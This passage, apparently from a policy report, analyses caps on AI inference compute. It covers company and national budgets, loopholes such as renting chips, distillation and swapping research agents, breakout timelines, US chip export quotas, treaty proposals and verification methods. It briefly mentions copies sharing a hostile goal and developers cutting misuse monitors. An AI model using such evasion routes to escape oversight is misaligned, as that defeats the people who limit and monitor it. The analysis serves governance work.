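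More external inference helps against some dangers but not others. It makes it harder for a company's leaders to keep a huge AI workforce for themselves. But it also gives criminals more copies to rent or hijack, and if the models share a hostile goal, a copy working for a customer is no safer than one working for the developer.

A minimum share for customers also rules out taking their compute for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its compute between capabilities research, safety research and customers. The regulator limits how much service customers lose and how long any new capability can be delayed. If catastrophe has a 75% probability at full speed, moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts that probability to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also took compute from capabilities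 research lowered it by less than one additional percentage point.

Gan's regulator isn't allowed to impose long delays, so the result isn't an argument against them. The probabilities also depend on assumptions about how much safety research helps, which nobody has measured. But the model shows that protecting customers' share can reduce safety.

### One fleet under three rules

Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that Anthropic, a leading developer, had a compute bill of $8.9 billion for the first half of 2026. Most of it went to research and development, and less than a third is estimated to have gone to serving customers.

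A hypothetical company with a similar split has a fleet of one million H100-equivalents. It uses 300,000 to serve customers, 200,000 to run AI agents for capabilities research, 400,000 for training and experiments, and 50,000 to run safety monitors. The other 50,000 are idle. At roughly one copy per H100-equivalent, the company runs about 550,000 copies, including the monitors.

The first rule caps total inference at 400,000 H100-equivalents. The company has to stop 150,000 copies, but it can choose which ones and move their chips to training and experiments, which this rule doesn't limit. The second rule, an internal cap, allows at most 15% of the fleet to be used for capabilities research, including training. The third is Aguirre's limit of 100,000 H100-equivalents per connected system.

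To estimate the effect on research, one can use a formula that Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, takes from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It makes the speed of software progress proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Here the AI agents supply all the labor, and "research compute" means the chips used for training and experiments. The table gives chips in thousands of H100-equivalents.

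| | No rule | Total cap, customers first | Total cap, research first | Internal cap | Per-system cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serving customers | 300 | 300 | 150 | 750 | 300 |
| Research agents | 200 | 50 | 200 | 50 | 200, in separate groups |
| Training and experiments | 400 | 550 | 550 | 100 | 400, in separate groups |
| Safety monitors | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Idle | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
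| All inference | 550 | 400 | 400 | 850 | 550 |
| Research speed | 1 | 0.54 | 1.15 | 0.25 | 1 or slightly less |

The total cap reduces the number of copies by 27%, but its effect on research depends on what the company gives up. If the company maintains service to its customers, it loses three-quarters of its research agents, and research runs at about half speed. If it halves that service instead, research speeds up by 15%, because the freed chips run more experiments. A company racing its competitors to build better AI might well choose the second option. To prevent this, a regulator would have to cap training and experiments too.

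The internal cap slows research fourfold and increases the number of copies by 55%, if the company can find customers for two and a half times as much service. It would probably have to cut its prices to attract them. If it can't find enough customers, it can leave chips idle, and the number of copies rises less.

The per-system cap changes neither number much. The customers' conversations already comply because they are separate systems. The research agents and the experiments whose results they use take up 600,000 H100-equivalents, so the company would have to divide them into at least six groups that don't use each other's work. People could still pass findings between the groups, as long as they changed the material enough to break the causal chain. In the experiments described earlier, several small teams often did better than one large one, so the split might do little harm to the company's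 research.

The research speeds are much less certain than the numbers of copies, because the formula leaves out human researchers and its exponents are disputed. If experiments matter more than the formula assumes, a total cap that doesn't limit them slows research even less.

### Work that fits two categories

When a model generates training data for its successor, such as practice problems, the compute it uses counts against the developer's budget under a total inference cap and against the developer's capabilities allowance under Dean and Larsen's ceiling. Aguirre would add it to the successor's training compute.

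If a cap on total inference exempts anything that contributes to training, a developer could save the transcripts of all its coding agents, train a model on a few of them and describe the agents' entire work as data generation. The exemption could be enormous, because the final training run is only the last step in making a model, as Denain and Wu point out for Epoch AI. Developers first run experiments at various sizes, generate synthetic data, test ideas and train whole models that they never release. A rule that classifies compute by what the chips were doing at the time, regardless of how the output is used later, would be much harder to get around.

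Aguirre's method doesn't count discarded models if people decide which ones to discard. A developer could train ten models with 5 × 10^26 FLOP each, keep the best and report half the permitted 10^27, although it had used five times the limit. Excluding the discarded models is reasonable if the aim is to measure what went into one model, but it would make no sense in a company-wide budget, because all ten runs use the company's chips.

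Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of another model (the teacher), raises the reverse problem, because the new model benefits from compute that someone else may have used. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) lists distillation among the ways around legal limits on training compute. Aguirre closes this loophole by counting the training of both models. A budget for each developer leaves it open if a different company trained the teacher, which gives developers a reason to buy AI-generated data instead of producing it.

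**Training on output generated for customers.** Suppose a customer asks a model to fix a program, and months later the developer uses the conversation to train its next model. A total inference cap would already have counted the conversation when it took place. An internal cap would have to count it too, because serving customers would otherwise give the developer an unlimited source of training data that doesn't use up its research allowance.

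Dean and Larsen count the compute used to generate conversations toward the capabilities total if the developer trains on those conversations, even if it paraphrases them first. In their example, these conversations account for 2% of the company's compute, which raises the capabilities total to 66% from the 64% used for research and development on capabilities.

But compute is a poor measure of what the data are worth. A developer could search a million conversations for the thousand most useful ones, and only a thousandth of the compute would count against its budget. That would give it an incentive to offer cheap or free service in whichever fields it most wanted data from. The developer also may not know during one reporting period what it will train on in the next. A ban on training on customer data would avoid both problems, but developers would lose a legitimate way to learn from their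 models' mistakes.

**Safety monitoring.** Many developers run a second model that checks conversations for misuse. A total inference cap would count the compute this monitor uses, leaving less for paying customers. In Dean and Larsen's example, monitors use about a fifth as much compute as serving customers does, so a developer at its cap could serve 21% more customers by switching them off.

If the rule exempts monitoring, the developer has an incentive to describe other work as monitoring. An agent that reviews code for signs of sabotage, for example, can also improve the code. It would be safer to exempt only models that return just a verdict, and to cap the exemption at, say, one quarter of the compute used by the work they check. That ratio would cover the monitors in Dean and Larsen's example. Their plan lists misuse monitors separately and doesn't count them toward the capabilities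 allowance, so a developer has no reason to cut them.

### Chips and models that belong to someone else

A budget based on ownership would count rented chips against the cloud provider's limit, so a developer could escape its own limit by renting everything. According to Downing, Anthropic's filing details contracts for about $800 billion worth of Google's TPU chips and other AI chips, so it matters a great deal whose limit rented chips count against. Counting them against the limit of whoever decides what they run removes the incentive to rent, but cloud providers would then need to know which of their customers belong to the same company.

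Sometimes the cloud provider runs the model itself, as Microsoft does when it serves OpenAI's models to its own customers. If this use counts against Microsoft's budget, OpenAI can keep growing by licensing its models to more hosts. If it counts against OpenAI's, the budget covers nearly all the copies of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI has to limit its licensees by contract. Counting the use against OpenAI's budget is better for preventing mass failures among copies of one model, while counting it against Microsoft's is better for limiting how many copies one company's leaders control.

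Developers can also get around internal limits by using each other's models for research, as Lifland points out. Suppose two companies each have 100,000 research agents to spare. If each runs its agents for the other, both can record the work as serving customers, and it even counts toward any minimum share reserved for customers. The swap gains them nothing under a total inference cap, which counts every agent regardless of who instructs it. An internal cap therefore has to include the research a developer does on other companies' models, which never appears in the logs of the developer's own chips.

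Epoch AI's best guess is that Google DeepMind uses slightly under half of Google's AI compute. If a fixed inference cap covered only DeepMind, Google could move agents to another division, where the cap wouldn't apply. Counting all of Google's chips would prevent this, but the cap would then have to leave room for Google's other products and its cloud customers.

Under a percentage ceiling, by contrast, a company gains from having a larger total. If all of Google's compute counts, a ceiling of 15% would equal more than 30% of the compute DeepMind uses. DeepMind could then do over twice as much capabilities research as an independent developer of the same size, and independent developers would have a reason to merge with companies that own many chips for other purposes. A percentage ceiling should therefore be based on the AI developer's compute alone, and any capabilities research elsewhere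 in the parent company should count towards the ceiling.

**Open-weight models run by others.** Once Moonshot has published the weights of K3.1 Pro, anyone with enough chips can run it, and Moonshot cannot count or stop the copies. Counting every copy against Moonshot's budget would effectively ban the release of popular models. But if no copies counted, a developer that had reached its cap could publish its weights and rely on other companies, including friendly ones, to run the model instead.

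The most workable choice is to count the compute against the budget of whoever runs the model. An American cloud company that ran K3.1 Pro would use up its own allowance, not that of Moonshot, the model's Chinese developer. Developers would still have some incentive to publish weights, but they would lose control of the copies and much of the income from them. Most small operators would fall below any reporting threshold. Aguirre's plan treats legal liability similarly, making companies that host the most dangerous systems liable for harm along with the companies that create them. It does not exempt open-weight models from safety rules.

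## How would a national budget relate to limits on a country's chips?

A limit on a country's chips caps the inference it could run, while a national deployment budget caps the inference it actually runs. A country bound only by a budget may keep far more chips than it needs, so it could break the budget within weeks. A chip limit alone would let the country multiply its inference several times over and still comply.

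### From chips to inference

The inference a country can run in a given period is

*I* = *C* × *p* × *u* × *t* × (1 − *τ*)

where *C* is the number of chips, *p* the rated speed of each chip in FLOP/s, *u* the fraction of that speed the chips achieve, *t* the time they run in seconds, and *τ* the share of that time that goes to training. A chip-stock limit fixes *C*, or *C* × *p* if it weights chips by performance. A deployment budget fixes *I* and lets the country choose everything else.

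Suppose a country has a million H100s, uses them for training half the time, and spends the other half running inference at 10% of their rated speed. It would perform about 1.6 × 10^27 inference operations a year, enough to run half a million copies of K3.1 Pro continuously.

Suppose a treaty limits the country to owning a million chips. If the country stops training, its inference doubles. If better software raises the achieved speed from 10% to 20%, its inference doubles again. And if the treaty counts chips without weighting them, the country can replace every H100 with a B200, which is about 2.5 times as fast. It would then run about ten times as much inference as before, or five million copies, and still own a million chips. Weighting the chips by performance would prevent only the last change, so the country could still quadruple its inference.

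Weighting also depends on ratings that can be badly wrong for inference. If the gap that SemiAnalysis measured between GB300s and H200s is typical, a country could swap its H200s for GB300s with the same total rating and process at least 17 times as many tokens. The new chips would use up a budget in FLOP faster, but would use up a budget in H100-equivalent hours at the same rate as the old ones.

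A chip limit still sets a maximum. The country in the example can't perform more than 3.2 × 10^28 operations a year with its million H100s, however cleverly it uses them, but that is twenty times as many as it performed at the start.

### Spare chips and breakout

If a country has a budget but no limit on its chips, it can own enough chips to exceed the budget quickly. Suppose the budget allows 3.2 × 10^26 FLOP of inference per year, which 100,000 H100s can perform at 10% of their rated speed. If the country has a million H100s and switches all of them to inference at the same speed on 1 January, it uses up the year's allowance in 36.5 days and is in violation from 6 February.

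If the country starts later, its remaining allowance runs out faster. If it uses the allowance evenly until 1 July, the remaining half lasts about 18 days. If it does so until 1 December, the remainder lasts three days.

For some dangers, it hardly matters when the yearly total runs out. The number of copies rises from about 100,000 to about a million on the first day, which could be enough for a sudden wave of attacks. A limit in FLOP/s would make the jump illegal at once, so other countries could object sooner, but it wouldn't make the jump any harder to carry out.

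The speed of breakout depends on the ratio of the chips a country has to the chips it needs to use its full budget. In the table, "extra work" means inference beyond the permitted rate.

| Chips held, relative to what the budget needs | Days to use up a full year's allowance | Days to do a year's allowance of extra work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.25 times | 292 | 1,460 |
| 2 times | 183 | 365 |
| 5 times | 73 | 91 |
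| 10 times | 37 | 41 |

These times matter only relative to how fast anyone can respond. Suppose inspectors take a month to notice a violation and governments take another month to agree on what to do. In those two months, a country with ten times the chips it needs will do about a year and a half's worth of extra work, while a country with 1.25 times the chips it needs will do 15 days' worth.

A country is unlikely to leave nine-tenths of its chips idle. It would more likely use them for training, which a budget for inference alone permits. Those chips would already have power and cooling, so the country could break out of the budget by doing little more than loading a finished model onto them. Chips in storage are less of a threat, because the country would first have to find or build data centres with enough electricity to run them.

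If the treaty instead limited the country to the 100,000 chips its budget needs, the country would have to make or smuggle another 900,000 to reach a million. If it secretly acquired 100,000 H100-equivalents per year (an invented figure), that would take nine years. This limit would protect much better against breakout, but the country would also give up far more, including chips that could have trained useful models and any reserve for an emergency, such as a sudden need to repair vulnerable software.

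### What each limit misses

| | Chip-stock limit | Inference budget |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spare chips at home | Covered | Missed |
| Chips rented abroad | Missed if the limit applies to territory | Covered if the budget follows the user |
| Better chips | Missed if it counts units, partly covered if it weights them | Covered if it counts operations |
| Longer hours or fuller use | Missed | Covered |
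| Moving chips from training to inference | Missed | Covered |
| Moving chips from inference to training | Missed | Missed |
| What inspectors have to know | Where the chips are | What the chips are doing |

Renting chips abroad is already a large business. Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to Chinese technology companies, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. The chips never entered China, so a limit on chips in China would not have covered them.

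If a Chinese company rents 100,000 H100-equivalents in Malaysia, a territorial limit counts them against Malaysia. A small country with cheap electricity could use up its whole allowance on foreign customers. The most sensible combination is probably to limit chips by territory, because inspectors can visit them there, and to limit inference by the nationality of whoever decides what the chips run. (The earlier difficulties over who counts as the user of a rented chip apply here too.)

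The chip limit should then be only a little higher than the budget requires. For example, a country might need 100,000 H100-equivalents for its permitted inference and 50,000 for permitted training, and keep another 25,000 for repairs and busy periods. If it used all 175,000 for inference, it would use up a year's inference allowance in 209 days. If new software doubled what each chip achieved, this would fall to about 104 days, so governments would have to recalculate the chip limit every year or two.

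### Chip quotas in practice

The United States has set numerical limits on the chips other countries may buy. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted countries into three groups. Close allies had no cap, while China and other countries under an American arms embargo could get almost nothing. Most of the rest could each import about 790 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) from 2025 through 2027. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so each country's cap equaled roughly 50,000 H100s. Small orders and chips for specially approved companies didn't count towards the cap.

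These caps never took full effect. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the framework, and a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally removed most of it, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

In the meantime, the government set a different kind of quota for China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule in force since 15 January 2026, lets American companies apply to sell China chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. The bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, had presumed it would refuse such applications. An exporter must now certify that it will ship no more than half as many units of a product to China and Macau as it ships to customers in the United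 States. If Nvidia has sold a million H200s for use in America, it can sell at most 500,000 to China and Macau.

This quota falls far short of limiting China's total computing capacity. It applies separately to each product, so Nvidia's sales don't reduce what its competitor AMD may sell. It also doesn't count chips that China already has or makes itself. Applicants must show that the buyer will control its customers' access to the chips for both training and inference, but this requirement is meant to keep out unauthorised users and doesn't limit how much inference authorised users run.

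The bureau also limited individual licences. By May 2026, it had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, according to The Next Web's *US clears H200 sales to 10 Chinese firms*. The fullest account of the licences came out in November, when the House Foreign Affairs Committee published the bureau's normally confidential records, as announced in *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). By 11 May, the bureau had approved 879,868 of the more than 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips requested, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

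Tencent and its subsidiaries had approval for 150,000 chips, twice the reported limit. Nvidia could sell 75,000 to one Tencent company and AMD could sell 75,000 to another, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, had the same arrangement. The limit therefore seems to have applied to each licence rather than each corporate group. A company-wide inference budget would face the same problem with subsidiaries.

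No chip that qualifies under the January rule is rated above about 1.3 H100s, so the approved chips amount to between 0.9 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents, less than OpenAI alone had at the end of 2025.

Few of these chips seem to have reached China. When the licences became public in May, Beijing had already told its technology companies to wait. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal". James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026) reports that China admitted its first H200s in August under its own import licences, but required each company to keep most of its American allowance outside the mainland. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s to China. For much of 2026, China's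 own limit on imports was probably tighter than the American one, since so many of the chips the US had approved went unsold.

The November rule comes closer to limiting use. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know that a data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries. They also need a licence to ship such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

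The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centres. Because inference is easier to split up than training, the rule probably restrains inference less.

The rule is in force, but the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that no further restrictions on sales of older Nvidia chips to China were necessary.

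All these measures are meant to keep the United States ahead. The Bureau of Industry and Security cites the need to maintain American "technological superiority" as a reason for the January rule, and the United States places no limit on its own chips. A quota set at half of American shipments also grows whenever American companies buy more of the product. It may preserve the lead, but it doesn't slow either country down. A mutual limit would have to apply to American chips too.

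### Treaties that would track the chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes limits that would apply to both the United States and China. The two countries would lead a coalition that finds existing AI chips, moves them into monitored facilities and tracks new ones from the factory. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10^22. Outside the monitored facilities, nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together. All four authors work at MIRI, the research institute that estimated the tradeoff between inference and training.

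Inspectors would first work out whether a facility's chips were training new models or running existing ones. Running existing models would remain legal, and the agreement sets no limit on the total compute used for it.

Scher and colleagues leave inference unrestricted because they want to stop development before anyone trains a dangerous model. They acknowledge that governments would have to control inference too, with more invasive measures, if a model could already cause a catastrophe when run or could do much of the work of AI research. AI companies now use large numbers of agents in their own research, so the second condition looks much closer to being met than it did in 2025. This strengthens the case for adding an inference budget to such an agreement.

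The exemption for small clusters also makes more sense for training than for inference. Sixteen H100s that each perform 10^15 useful operations per second would take two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But 750 clusters of that size would together have 12,000 H100-equivalents, as many as the earlier example of mass surveillance needed. The 750 clusters would cost $375 million at the price Scher and colleagues give, about $500,000 for 16 H100s. Sixteen H100s can barely hold K3.1 Pro, but a smaller model would fit comfortably.

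The agreement would also leave the chips intact, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the risk of breakout. A country that abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence before anyone could stop it. If governments instead dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, that country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues accept the risk to preserve the benefits of existing AI, and hope that strong verification and a real willingness to enforce the agreement would be enough.

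A country could break a limit on inference with even less warning than a limit on training. If it threw inspectors out of a data centre with 100,000 H100s and ran the chips at 40% of their rated speed, it would take seven hours to pass the 10^24 FLOP limit on training and 290 days to reach 10^27. But that same afternoon it could start running more copies of an existing model than allowed.

AI Futures' scenario *AI 2040* recommends a different deal, called Plan A. Under the plan, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately enter "a regime of mutually assured compute destruction", in which a country that tries to race ahead could lose its data centres.

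None of these measures caps total inference. With dozens of companies near the frontier, the world might well run more copies than it would otherwise. But the threat of destruction addresses breakout, and it gives each side a strong reason to track the other's chips, because it can only destroy data centres it knows about.

The threat to attack data centres is less convincing against excess inference than against a long training project. If AI copies spend two weeks finding weaknesses in another country's power grid, destroying the chips afterwards doesn't make the grid safe again. A government may also hesitate to attack a nuclear-armed country's data centres for running 30% more copies than its allowance.

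### Dividing a world total

A treaty with national budgets would have to set the size of each country's budget. Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters put about 75% of their computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's chips and is more than a year old, so the shares are very rough.

Suppose that, of the 16 million H100-equivalents in service at the end of 2025, the United States has 12 million, China 2.4 million and all other countries 1.6 million. Suppose also that a treaty allows the world as much inference each year as 8 million H100-equivalents could do if they ran all year. The table gives national allowances in millions of H100-equivalents. The last two columns show how long each country would take to use up a year's allowance if it ran all its chips.

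| Basis for sharing | United States | China | All others | Time for the United States | Time for China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Current chips | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 | 183 days | 183 days |
| Equal for the United States and China | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0.8 | 110 days | Over a year |
| Economic output | 2.1 | 1.4 | 4.6 | 63 days | 207 days |
| Population | 0.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 | 10 days | 207 days |

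Dividing the allowance in proportion to the chips each country has now would halve each country's maximum and keep the American lead at five to one. China would have good reason to see this as making the export controls permanent. Equal allowances would cut the American maximum by 70% and let China increase its own by half, and it would be very hard to persuade the US government to accept that.

China's allowance is almost the same whether the treaty bases it on economic output or population, because China's share of both is about 17%. The American allowance is about six times as large when based on economic output as when based on population.

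A budget without chip limits might not satisfy China even if the allowances were equal, because it wouldn't give the two countries equal security. As the last two columns show, the United States would still own five times as many chips and could exceed its allowance in under four months, while China couldn't exceed its allowance at all without getting more chips.

A formula based on current chips would give both countries a reason to buy as many as possible before the count if negotiators announced its date in advance. Using a past date would avoid this, but neither side would have a verified count for that date. Each country's share also depends on whether chips are counted by location or by user. China's share would be larger under a count by user, which would include the chips that Chinese companies rent in Southeast Asia.

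Smaller countries would probably object to any formula that gives most of the total to two governments. The first two rows of the table leave 0.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else. Split evenly among 190 countries, that is about 4,200 each, far below the 50,000 that the Diffusion Framework would have let most of them import.

### What nuclear agreements suggest

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 missile launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. It therefore restricted both the weapons ready for use and the equipment in reserve. A country with 700 deployed could keep only 100 more in reserve, a margin of 14%.

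But New START didn't limit warheads in storage, and many missiles could carry more warheads than they had on them. Either country could have quickly exceeded the treaty's limit by loading stored warheads onto existing missiles, much as a country could exceed an inference budget by switching spare chips to inference. The treaty survived for years with this gap. Each side had thousands of warheads and was confident that it could retaliate, so a rapid increase by the other wouldn't have been decisive. Nobody knows whether a rapid increase in inference compute would be decisive.

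The treaty's counting rules were also crude. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. This suggests that a chip agreement could work with a rough unit such as the H100-equivalent, if both sides accept it. But the errors could be much larger for chips and would change with every generation. Chips, unlike missiles, also earn money, so governments would face more pressure to keep them. And the United States and Russia had roughly equal arsenals when they agreed on equal limits, whereas American and Chinese chip stocks are far from equal.

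The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran paired a limit on equipment with a limit on stored material. Iran agreed to enrich uranium in no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years and to keep no more than 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for fifteen years. It had installed about 19,000 centrifuges, and most of the surplus went into storage under international monitoring. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough material for one bomb from two or three months to about a year.

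Both limits contributed to this. If a bomb requires an amount of enrichment work *Q*, the existing stockpile already contains *S* of it, and the centrifuges can do *R* per month, then the breakout time in months is

(*Q* − *S*) / *R*

Suppose *Q* is 100, *S* is 60 and *R* is 20, so breakout takes two months. If the deal cuts the stockpile, *S*, to 10 and the centrifuges' monthly output, *R*, to 7.5, breakout takes twelve months. Cutting only the centrifuges' output would have given 5.3 months, and cutting only the stockpile 4.5.

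Chips are fairly similar to centrifuges, and a chip agreement could likewise put surplus chips into sealed storage. But while the stockpile limit restricted what Iran could accumulate, a yearly inference budget lets a country accumulate finished work indefinitely. After ten years of compliance, the country in the earlier example would have done as much inference as it could do in one year of breakout. It could keep the resulting software, designs and training data on a few hard drives, and inspectors couldn't measure that work by weight as they could uranium.

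*Q* is also unknown for AI. Physicists know roughly how much enriched uranium a bomb needs, but nobody knows how much inference it takes to overpower a state or design a much more capable model. Negotiators could calculate how many days a country would need to exceed its allowance, but not how many it would need to do something irreversible.

Neither agreement lasted. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed its limits the following year. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026. If a country leaves an agreement on AI, the effect will depend on how many chips it has then, which is a strong argument for pairing any budget with a limit on chips.

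### What governments said in September 2026

The idea of an agreement between the US and China got unusual attention in September 2026, shortly before a planned meeting between President Trump and President Xi. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published a letter calling for the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. OpenAI's Sam Altman also called for a coordinated slowdown. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports that both governments rejected the idea.

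Trump wrote on 14 September that the only guardrail the United States needed was a strong and smart president, and that whoever won AI would win. The same day, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, called the American debate "fear-mongering" that would hinder sound global governance of AI.

Amodei's letter also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on Chinese companies' remote access to data centres abroad. China's commerce ministry criticised the letter, and Stan (2026) sums up its response in the title *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. Beijing would understandably distrust a proposal that combined a mutual limit on the pace of AI development with chip restrictions on China alone.

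American politicians mostly objected for the opposite reason. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge over China. Bessent wanted AI companies to answer for what they built, but he also wanted the country to stay ahead. *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), published by the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes Chinese experts who saw both the calls for a slowdown and the opposition to it as attempts to contain China. Congress was divided and had done little to regulate AI, according to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026).

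According to PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026), AI governance was expected to be on the U.S. and Chinese leaders' agenda, although each country saw the other as the problem. Paul Triolo, an analyst at the advisory firm DGA, told Forlini that Xi wanted a serious dialogue about frontier model safety, but that the countries had yet to agree on basics such as which models to test and how. Another analyst, George Chen of The Asia Group, expected them to discuss a promise not to weaponise AI and principles for preventing attacks on banks and infrastructure by criminals and other non-state groups.

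## Can total inference be measured and verified?

Inspectors with access to every large data centre could already verify a crude cap on total computing. They would count the chips, seal the surplus and assume that the rest ran at full capacity. Finding out what the chips were doing is much harder, and most of the tools for doing so without exposing a company's or country's secrets aren't ready. How well governments can verify a budget therefore depends heavily on the kind of budget they choose.

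### Four claims

A company or country that says it is within its budget may be making up to four claims. The table shows which ones a verifier has to check under each kind of cap.

| Claim | Cap on all computing | Cap on total inference | Cap on selected uses, such as internal research |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips exist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How hard they worked | Only if there are chips to spare | Only if there are chips to spare | Yes |
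| Whether they ran inference or training | No | Only to deduct training | Yes |
| Which model ran, and for whom | No | No | Yes |

If a company owns a million H100-equivalents and may use 400,000 of them for inference, a regulator could count every running chip as doing inference unless the company proves otherwise. The company would then have to show that 600,000 chips were training or switched off, but nobody would have to read customers' conversations. A ceiling on internal research is much harder to verify, because an auditor has to know who gave an agent its instructions and why. The same agent writing the same software counts towards the ceiling if it is working for the company's researchers, but not if it is working for a customer.

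*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a design for checking what AI chips run, argues that verifying only aggregates, such as the split between training and inference, won't be sufficient. This objection is strong for a treaty that bans particular kinds of AI development, because forbidden work can fit inside a permitted total, but weaker for one that aims only to limit how many copies of an AI run.

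Lifland divides the auditors' job into checking that the compute they can see matches the company's account, and checking that there is no compute they can't see. A perfect log of a million chips is little use for verifying a cap if the company has another 100,000 chips that the auditors don't know about.

### Counting the chips

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that compute is measurable and that only a few companies have large amounts of it. It lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things verifiers could check now or soon.

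*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors can keep track of chips by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. This needs no new technology, but the host government has to let the inspectors in.

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering signals from servers around the world. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose answer arrives within ten milliseconds can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. This method would require new chips, or a second processor beside each existing one. It would also require strong protection for the secret key that identifies the chip, because the reported location could not be trusted if someone extracted the key.

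Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips, while a data centre's work can be split among many small sites. The hardest chips to find are those sold before tracking began. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's fleet could be off by around 30% either way, which is far too imprecise for a treaty. Inspectors who could compare a chipmaker's sales records with its customers' purchase records should get a much more accurate count, because both sides would have to falsify their records to hide a sale.

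### Measuring how hard they worked

If a country has only as many chips as its budget requires, a verifier can assume that they all run all the time, without measuring their actual use. A country with spare chips has to show that some of them stood idle. The close chip limit discussed earlier would therefore make a budget easier to check as well as harder to break.

Electricity meters are good evidence of whether a data centre is running its chips, since the chips can't be running if it draws almost no power. They are poor evidence of how many operations the chips performed. A chip that spends most of its time waiting for memory still uses a lot of power, and in the serving tests described earlier, chips achieved from under 1% to about 10% of their rated speed. A budget in FLOP would therefore need better data than an electricity bill, but a budget in chip-hours would not, because it counts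 each hour the same regardless of how many operations the chip performs.

Operators already collect detailed data on inference. Chips report their own power use, and serving software records every token. But these records belong to the company subject to the limit, so a regulator would need a way to confirm that they are complete and have not been falsified.

### Telling inference from training

Chips that train a large model together must exchange enormous amounts of data, while separate copies of a finished model only need to receive and send text. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could use this difference by limiting the connections between groups of chips. In their example, 128 chips have fast links to each other and a very slow link to everything else.

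At the efficiency assumed earlier, 128 H100s running K3.1 Pro would process about 61,000 tokens per second, or a quarter of a megabyte per second at four bytes per token. Updates to all of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters, at two bytes each, total 5.6 TB, which would take almost nine months to send once over a link of that capacity. Training methods that exchange less data would shorten this time, but they would have to shorten it a great deal to make training practical. Scher and Thiergart think the method would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to anyone's code.

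Slow links stop chips from joining a large training run but still allow inference. Much of the work on verification also aims to restrict training while allowing inference. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, by Amodo, a company that builds verification technology, gives the example of verifying a claim that certain chips are running inference and not training. Under a deployment budget, a company would often want to prove that its chips are running training and not inference, so that they don't count against its inference allowance.

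To check that claim, a verifier could repeat part of a declared training job and compare the results. If the two sides are rival states, they would have to do this in a data centre that both trust not to leak secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to reduce the need for trust. The system would tap the network cables of existing servers, recompute some of the work and release only a report in a format that both sides had agreed on beforehand. The paper is a working draft from MIRI, and the system is not yet ready to install.

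Inspectors might also infer the type of work from outside signs such as power consumption. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult if a state is trying to mislead the inspectors, though temporary access to the code would help them learn which signs each kind of work produces.

### Which model ran, and for whom

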